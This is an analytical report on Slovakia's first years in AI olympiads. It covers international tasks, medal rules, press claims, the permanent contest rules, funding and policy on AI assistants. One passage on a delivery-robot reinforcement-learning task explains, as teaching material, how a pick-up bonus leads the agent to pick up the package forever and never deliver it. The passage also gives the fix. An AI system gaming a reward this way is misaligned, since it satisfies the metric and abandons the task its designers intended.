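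A natural way to score the task is by the share of animals found. On IOAI's usual scale, a program that finds 72% gets 70 points if the baseline finds 30% and the best program 90%. For the supervised contest, the organisers could make the game harder by allowing fewer questions or giving more wrong answers. A student who had only crossed animals off at home would then struggle.

IOAI had used a similar game in Beijing the year before, with the roles reversed. *IOAI 2025 Day 1* (2025), from an IOAI solution repository, describes a task in which contestants wrote a program that chose hints such as "weapon" or "society" for a target word. A language model on the judging server read up to ten hints and chose its ten best guesses from a word list. The score depended on how confidently the model picked the target.

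Contestants could use language models with under a billion parameters. An obvious solution is to use one of these in place of the guesser, try every hint, keep the one that most raises the target's probability, and repeat. With 100 possible hints, choosing a sequence of ten this way takes at most 955 trials, while checking every possible sequence would take about 6 × 10¹⁹. This method has the same weakness as the search in the Slovak food task, which picks out the dishes that the prediction model gets wrong. Here the search picks out hints that work on the substitute model, and some of them will be of little help to the real guesser.

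### A task the Slovak course did not cover

In another of the 2026 home tasks, students trained a model to steer a delivery robot to a package and then to the right destination while avoiding obstacles. This calls for reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards for its own actions instead of from labelled examples. NCDTV listed it among the areas covered by Steinhübl's tasks in Astana. The four areas of the Slovak course did not include it, so the team probably had to learn it separately, perhaps from this task.

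The program starts with random moves. Suppose that a delivery earns 100 points and that every move of delay reduces the reward by 10%. When the robot first reaches the destination with the package by chance, the program records that the last move was worth 100. The next time the robot reaches the square before that, the program values that square at 90, and the one before it at 81. The values spread backwards from the destination until the robot can follow them there. The program also has to track whether the robot is carrying the package, because the best move from the same square differs before and after the pick-up.

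Random moves rarely lead to a delivery on a large map, so a designer might add a smaller reward of, say, 10 points for picking up the package. But if the robot can put the package down and pick it up again, doing this forever is worth about 47 points in total, after the reductions for delay, while a delivery from nine squares away is worth 43. The program will then learn to keep picking up the package and never deliver it. Giving the bonus only once per package solves the problem.

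The best argument for a home round that doesn't count may be that someone who has made this mistake there in July will spot it quickly in August.

### What a bronze medal means

About half of the contestants at IOAI and EUROAI win medals, in the ratio of one gold to two silver to three bronze, as at the informatics olympiad. A bronze medal therefore does not mean third place, unlike in sport.

For Astana, half of the 471 contestants is 235.5. Splitting this in the ratio 1:2:3 gives about 39 gold, 78 silver and 118 bronze medals, though ties and rounding can shift these numbers a little. Gold therefore went to roughly the top 39 contestants, silver to roughly those ranked 40th to 117th, and bronze to those from about 118th to 235th.

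So Jozef Steinhübl finished ahead of at least half of the contestants and behind about a quarter. That is a good result, especially since each country had already picked its contestants from among its best students. Roughly 117 other students in Astana won the same medal.

If the medal quota in Cluj-Napoca was based on all 94 contestants, there would be about 8 gold, 16 silver and 23 bronze medals. The Slovak bronze would then mean a place between about 25th and 47th.

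The robot challenge did not affect the medals. Under IOAI's 2025 rules, medals depend only on the individual contest, and The Times of Central Asia described the same system for 2026.

### Two statements in the press release

In its release of 18 August, NCDTV credited the bronze from Cluj-Napoca to a four-member Slovak team. RKB reported one bronze medal for Slovakia at a contest where students compete individually, as Korzhumbayev also noted. The Ukrainian federation named its medalists, reporting two golds and two students without medals.

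One Slovak student almost certainly won the medal, though neither NCDTV nor RKB named that student. The release could in theory mean that Slovakia came third in the team ranking, in which Ukraine came second. That is very unlikely, because a team with one bronze among four students would have had to beat nearly every other country. If the ranking included online entrants, those countries would include Kazakhstan, whose team won a gold, two silvers and a bronze.

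For Astana, by contrast, NCDTV wrote that Steinhübl represented Slovakia and mentioned no other contestant, although four students had qualified. Most likely all four went and the press office named only the medallist, since the same release refers to a Slovak delegation and quotes Andrejková on "our students" at both contests. RKB reported the medal but not the size of the team, so the number remains unconfirmed.

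The difference matters for judging the result because one medal from four contestants is half of what an average team would win under the medal rule, while one medal from a single contestant is a perfect record.

### Slovak results against those of other countries

If Slovakia filled all its places, eight students won two medals, or 25%. An average group of eight would have won four.

With so few contestants, this doesn't show that the Slovaks were weaker than average. If eight students each had an independent 50% chance of a medal, they would win two or fewer about 14% of the time. If Steinhübl was the only Slovak in Astana, two of five students won medals, which is as close to half as a group of five can get.

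Czechia is the fairest comparison, because it also entered IOAI for the first time in 2026 and had chosen four students for it. The Czechs won a silver and a bronze in Astana, which was exactly the average, and no medals in Cluj-Napoca. Slovakia also won two medals over the summer, but both were bronze. Czechia has about twice the population, but that advantage is smaller than it seems when both countries send teams of the same size.

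Other countries did far better in Astana. A country can enter up to two teams of four, according to the online encyclopedia article *International Olympiad in Artificial Intelligence*, and several of the strongest entered two. Poland's results come from Polskie Radio's *Polish students excel at the international AI Olympics* (2026), Romania's from The Next Web's *Romania beat far richer nations at the AI Olympiad* (2026), and those of the Philippines from AlphaGalileo's *Philippines bags silver, bronze medals in int'l AI Olympiad debut*.

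| Country at IOAI 2026 | Contestants | Medals | Gold medals | First IOAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Russia | 8 | 8 | 7 | no |
| Poland | 8 | 8 | 4 | no |
| Romania | 8 | 8 | 3 | no |
| Philippines | 4 | 4 | 0 | yes |
| Czechia | 4 (places) | 2 | 0 | yes |
| Slovakia | 4 (places) | 1 | 0 | yes |

The table makes Slovakia look worse than it should, because the countries that get into the news are also the ones that win the most medals. All 28 students from the first four countries won medals. The other 443 contestants won about 207, a rate of 47%, which is still well above one in four.

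Experience explains only some of the gap. Romanian students had already won 27 medals at the two world olympiads before the summer, Agerpres reported. But the Philippines won a silver and three bronzes at its first attempt. Belarus, another newcomer, also won silver and bronze medals, according to BelTA's *Medals in AI. How Belarus prepares winners of international Olympiads* (2026).

NCDTV concluded from the two bronzes that Slovak students have "exceptional potential" in AI. Andrejková said the medals confirmed that the country has exceptionally gifted young people who can succeed against strong international competition. Her claim is reasonably well supported if it is about individuals. At least two Slovak students finished in the top half of an international field in the first year that the country had an olympiad to find them.

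"Exceptional" overstates Slovakia's performance as a country. Two medals from eight places is an ordinary result for a newcomer, perhaps a slightly disappointing one. Seven or eight medals would have justified the word, since eight average contestants would win that many only about 3.5% of the time. The release also omits the rule for awarding medals, so most readers will think a bronze means third place in the world.

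Neither NCDTV nor RKB reported the scores of the students who didn't win medals. These scores would be more informative than the medal count, which doesn't distinguish a student who missed a bronze by two points from one who scored nothing, even though the two would need quite different preparation.

In November, Teraz.sk's *Žiaci získali na medzinárodných olympiádach 51 medailí* (2026) reported 51 Slovak medals at international olympiads and named AI among the new fields. If that total includes both AI bronzes, they make up about 4% of it. IOAI has scheduled its 2027 contest in Singapore for 4 to 10 July. A Slovak final in mid-April would leave the team about 11 weeks to prepare, four fewer than in 2026.

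## The permanent rules for later years

In its second year, the olympiad changes from a university project to a regular school contest run by NIVaM, an institute of the education ministry. The permanent rules have no approval date, but their reference number, 2026/16948, helps to narrow it down. The education ministry's call for competition rules, *Výzva na podávanie žiadostí o schválenie organizačného poriadku súťaže alebo predmetovej olympiády* (2026), has the number 2026/15120 and the same department code. If the ministry numbers its files in order, it registered the olympiad's rules after publishing the call on 12 May 2026. Applications closed on 5 June.

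Under the ministry's directive, two experts then have 15 working days to review an application, a third weighs their opinions, and the state secretary decides. Applicants must hear the result by 31 August. The ministry therefore most likely approved the rules in July or August 2026, though late June is possible if NIVaM applied early. Approval lasts five years, so the rules should cover the school years 2026/27 to 2030/31, about three years longer than the DiTEdu grant.

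NIVaM seems to have written the permanent rules in a hurry. A footnote left over from a template describes the document as only a recommended model, and one article uses the abbreviation for the informatics olympiad instead of OAI. Another article opens with a list of topics that includes measures against conflicts of interest, but it contains no such measures. This omission could cause trouble because a teacher with a student in the contest may sit on a regional committee.

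### From home preparation to the selection camp

| | Pilot year, 2025/26 | Permanent rules |
|---|---|---|
| Organiser | NCDTV | NIVaM |
| Money | DiTEdu project | ministry contract and regional school offices |
| First stage | 96-hour course and home round | online home preparation |
| Second stage | none | regional round, normally in person |
| National final | 24 students in Košice | best successful solvers from each region |
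| Training camp | two planned before the final | after the final, usually 12 students |
| Primary schools | no | planned from 2027/28, without a national final |

Students must reach a set score in "home preparation" to enter the regional round, so the name is a little misleading. A teacher at each school registers them on the platform Edupage and guides them towards correct solutions. Counting this stage as a round gives the olympiad the three levels that the directive requires.

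The rules do not guarantee a replacement for the 96-hour course. They mention online teaching to support students but set no hours or syllabus, and lectures and seminars are optional. For a student whose school does not teach machine learning, this could be a bigger change than the new rounds.

Slovakia has eight regions, and the pilot's 37 solvers would have averaged fewer than five per region. Several regions may therefore hold one contest together and rank their students separately. NIVaM sets the number of finalists from each region in its annual instructions. Three per region would again make 24. The fourth-best student in a strong region might then miss the final while a weaker student from another region qualifies, which would lower the level of the final a little but spread the contest across the country. A region has no finalists if none of its students reach the pass mark.

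Unlike many older olympiads, the AI olympiad has no district rounds, which protects it from one ground for cancellation. Under the directive, the ministry may cancel a contest's rules if fewer than half of the eligible schools sign up for its district rounds, a threshold that a young AI contest could easily miss.

If Slovakia again sends four students to each international contest, eight of the 12 at the camp will travel. The selection combines results from the camp and earlier rounds, which should reduce the influence of one bad morning, the main weakness of the pilot's selection. The rules don't specify how much each result counts. The chair of the national committee then proposes the teams to NIVaM.

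NIVaM publishes the dates of the rounds in an annual calendar. It is unclear when the 2026/27 rounds take place or how many students have entered. Within 20 working days of the highest round, the national committee must send the ministry a report on how many schools took part, with the results list of the final and the names and schools of the top three at every level.

### Two kinds of tasks and who marks them

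The rules describe the first kind of task as focused on theory, an odd label because students train new models or improve existing ones. The fine-tuning part of the accent task would belong here. A jury of several people checks the solutions, so it can consider a model's quality and point out mistakes to the student.

In practical tasks, students use existing AI tools for something creative. NIVaM describes the tasks at IOAI in almost the same words, so it probably took the division into two kinds of task from IOAI. In both kinds, grading software checks some of the programs, and the jury is not allowed to change a student's code. Each task sheet has to explain how the task is scored, so another sheet could contain a faulty example like the one in the accent task.

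The national committee prepares and evaluates the tasks in every round. Its members are the chairs of the regional committees, the head of the task authors, and representatives of the two organisations that vouch for the contest's academic quality, the Slovak Informatics Society and the AI platform AIslovakIA. Eight regional chairs, the head author and one person from each organisation would make 11 members. The directive allows at most ten, including the committee's chair, so at least one person will have to fill two roles.

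UPJŠ and NCDTV no longer have a formal role. The final should usually take place at a university, so Košice could host it again. People from the pilot may well join the committee.

### Successful solvers and winners

A student usually needs at least half the points to be a "successful solver". The winners are the student with the most points and everyone with more than 70%. The eight finalists below and their scores on two versions of a 300-point contest are invented. Half the points is 150, and 70% is 210.

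| Student | Hard paper | Result | Easy paper | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 186 | winner | 279 | winner |
| B | 171 | successful | 264 | winner |
| C | 148 | none | 252 | winner |
| D | 141 | none | 240 | winner |
| E | 120 | none | 225 | winner |
| F | 105 | none | 213 | winner |
| G | 87 | none | 210 | successful |
| H | 60 | none | 141 | none |

The students rank in the same order on both papers, but the hard paper has one winner and the easy paper has six. Student G is not a winner on the easy paper because 210 points is exactly 70%, and winners need more than 70%. The number of winners therefore depends heavily on the difficulty of the tasks and is a poor way to compare years.

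The rules do not specify what the 70% refers to, but it is almost certainly the possible points. If it were 70% of the top score, the limit on the hard paper would be 130.2 points, and C and D would be winners without being successful solvers.

International scores suggest that hard papers will be common in this field. The winner of EUROAI 2026 scored just over half the points. Under the Slovak rule, that student would have been the only winner, and most of the other medallists would probably not have counted as successful solvers. At IOAI, the best contestant would have cleared the 70% limit by less than nine points.

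For the final, the national committee may make an exception and adjust the pass mark after seeing the results, usually so that about half the contestants pass. On the hard paper, it could lower the mark to 141 so that C and D also pass. Adjusting the pass mark cannot change who wins.

In the home stage, the pass mark can instead be too easy to reach. Suppose NIVaM reused the accent task and awarded points in proportion to accuracy. A program that returns ordinary text unchanged is about 87% accurate, so a student who submitted one and skipped Part 1 would get almost 61 points out of 100 and go through to the regional round. A pass mark of half the points works only if a useless program scores close to zero, as it does on IOAI's scale.

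### Three working days to complain

Students have three working days after the results come out to complain about them or about how the round was run. They write to NIVaM and to the chair of the regional or national committee. If the results came out on a Friday evening, as UPJŠ planned in Košice, the deadline would be the following Wednesday.

The chair decides disputed cases. NIVaM set no deadline for a reply and provided no appeal outside the olympiad, so a complaint about a mark goes back to the people responsible for the marking. This is easier to accept for automatic scores, which anyone can recalculate from the same files, than for marks based on a juror's view of ingenuity. Committees must keep marked work for a year, which makes a later check possible, but the rules give students no explicit right to see the work.

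### Who pays for what

The state's regional school offices pay for the regional rounds with money from the ministry. NIVaM pays for the final, the camp and the trips abroad under its contract with the ministry. That contract sets out and funds NIVaM's tasks for the year, and it lists organising subject olympiads and competitions first. The olympiad's budget also covers fees for the people who write the tasks. The rules contain no amounts.

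For the first year, the ministry will pay at most the amount in the budget NIVaM attached to its application. After that, NIVaM must propose each calendar year's budget by 30 June of the previous year. This is early for a contest that depends on foreign hosts. IOAI changed its 2026 host in March 2026, so a budget proposed in June 2025 would have been based on the wrong country. EUROAI is easier to plan for because it has already named its next two hosts, Serbia and Czechia, both within about a day's drive.

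The ministry pays for international trips only as far as its budget allows, so funding for the four places at IOAI is not guaranteed. Sponsors could help with the cost. NIVaM's rules for the informatics olympiad explicitly allow contributions from partner organisations and sponsors. The AI rules do not include this provision, but the directive lets organisers use outside money for prizes and other costs.

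Schools can also earn money from their students' results. A school gets five, four or three points for a first, second or third place in the national round of a subject olympiad, and ten, nine or eight for the same places in an international round. The ministry divides the money it has set aside by the total number of points all schools have earned, and pays each school's founder that amount for each point. Only contests on an annual list count, and it is unclear whether the AI olympiad is on it. It is also unclear from the directive how to treat medals. Counting a bronze as third place, worth eight points, would be generous at IOAI, because about a quarter of contestants win one.

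### AI in ordinary lessons

The directive requires an olympiad to build on the state curriculum, and when the pilot began, it was hard to argue that an AI olympiad did. That began to change in March 2026, when the education ministry added AI literacy to the primary curriculum, to be taught from the 2026/27 school year. The youngest pupils learn that machines learn from data, and write simple prompts with a teacher's help. Older pupils learn how the quality of data affects the results. By the ninth year, pupils should know about large language models and AI agents, be able to judge their output, and acknowledge when they have used AI.

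The olympiad's primary category is due to start a year later, so its first entrants will have had one year of these lessons. The directive also allows students in the first four years of eight-year grammar schools, who are about the same age, to enter this category.

Secondary schools are a little behind. On 1 September 2026, the ministry brought into force an amendment to the grammar school curriculum that adds AI literacy to the general goals and to the description of what graduates should know. In mathematics-track schools, it also covers the difference between solving a problem with an algorithm and learning from data. Systematic teaching should follow in 2027/28, and according to the ministry's roadmap, secondary schools will switch to new curricula in September 2027. Students competing in 2026/27 will therefore have benefited little from the reform.

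Even the full reform will not prepare students for the olympiad's current tasks. The ministry's *AI v škole*, a paper on the aims of AI teaching, says schools do not need mathematics to explain machine learning. It recommends that pupils try training a simple ready-made model and that only advanced ones build a simple learning mechanism themselves. A student could meet all these aims without knowing how to fine-tune SlovakBERT. But the paper also says that students with a deeper interest should have a chance to learn more, which the olympiad can provide.

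The lessons are a better guide to what primary pupils could do in a contest. For example, organisers could hand out 200 photographs of cats and dogs, 30 of them mislabelled. Pupils would find and correct the wrong labels, retrain a ready-made model and explain why the result improved. This task needs almost no programming, though the permanent rules would still require pupils to submit a program.

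### Which AI assistants students may use

Students in the olympiad must submit independent work and compete honestly. NIVaM's rules contain no clause on chatbots, and the practical tasks depend on AI tools, so the permission has to come from each task sheet or from the annual instructions. The earlier contests are not much help as a precedent:

| Contest | AI assistants |
|---|---|
| Home round, 2025/26 | no rule in the two known task sheets |
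| Final in Košice, 2026 | unknown |
| EUROAI 2026 | unknown |
| IOAI 2025 | GPT-4o-mini with a limit per query, all others banned |
| IOAI 2026, main contest | unknown |
| GAITE at IOAI | hints and possibly more language-model support |

A student can use a language model as part of a solution or to help write it. In the fine-tuning part of the accent task, students could use no model except SlovakBERT. This rule prohibits sending the test sentences to a chatbot, but it does not clearly prohibit asking a chatbot to write the training program. NIVaM could settle this with one sentence in the annual instructions, without changing the permanent rules.

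GAITE is the IOAI category for newcomers to science olympiads. Its contestants get the same tasks as everyone else on both days, but the best receive awards rather than medals. IOAI evidently doesn't consider scores achieved with GAITE's help comparable with those from the main contest. NIVaM's rules describe GAITE, but Slovakia is an unlikely candidate because it has competed in science olympiads for decades.

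The track for AI systems at IOAI 2026 should provide the most direct measurement of how well AI does on such tasks. It is unclear what scores the systems reached, so they can't yet be compared with the students' points. Those scores matter less for the home stage, because the published tasks called for familiar kinds of programs and came with detailed instructions. The AI agents available in late 2026 can write such a program, run it and correct its errors, so a good solution sent in from home is weak evidence that the student understands it.

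### Supervision or open use

A ban on using AI assistants at home would be almost impossible to enforce and would mostly put honest students at a disadvantage. In *AI v škole*, the ministry likewise argues that bans are ineffective for schoolwork because AI tools are widely available and their use is increasingly hard to detect.

There are also good reasons to allow assistants at home. A student whose teacher knows little about neural networks can ask a chatbot at any hour why a model overfits. Because no course is guaranteed, this may be the only expert help some students get. People who build models now work with assistants too, and students who do the same can practise finding mistakes in a chatbot's code, which is a useful skill.

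Because the home stage also selects students, having AI do the work can be unfair to others, but this is much less of a problem under the new structure than it was in the pilot. Suppose 40 students submit solutions and AI did all the work for ten of them. If the best 24 go straight to the final, those ten could take ten places, leaving 14 for the other 30 students. Under the permanent rules, everyone who reaches the pass mark enters the regional round, so the ten displace nobody and then have to solve new tasks under supervision.

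This protection has a weakness, because the national committee sets the pass mark after grading the home solutions. If many programs are nearly perfect, the committee could be tempted to raise the pass mark, which would exclude students who had worked alone. Fixing the pass mark in advance would be safer.

*AI v škole* suggests a sensible approach for the home stage, in which the teacher decides where students may use AI and students state which parts they used it for. Nobody can fully verify these statements, but students would have less reason to lie if the use were allowed. The paper also recommends that students do some work in settings where teachers can limit access to AI. The regional round and the final are the obvious places for that.

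Even there, instead of imposing a complete ban, the organisers could give everyone the same assistant with the same limit, as IOAI did in 2025. That would satisfy the directive's principle of equal conditions, which is hard to reconcile with some students using expensive subscriptions. But a strong assistant could solve a routine task for everyone and leave little to separate the students, so the tasks would have to become harder or less familiar. For the final and the camp, the best policy is probably to allow whatever IOAI allows that summer, since the aim is to find students who will do well under those conditions.

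The rules call for a good internet connection in the computer rooms for the regional round, so the organisers would have to restrict it to approved sites to keep students from using chatbots. The rules also allow NIVaM to move the regional round or the final online in special situations, or when organisational and technical conditions require it. If the regional round moved online, students who let AI do their work could, as in the pilot, take places in the final from those who did not.
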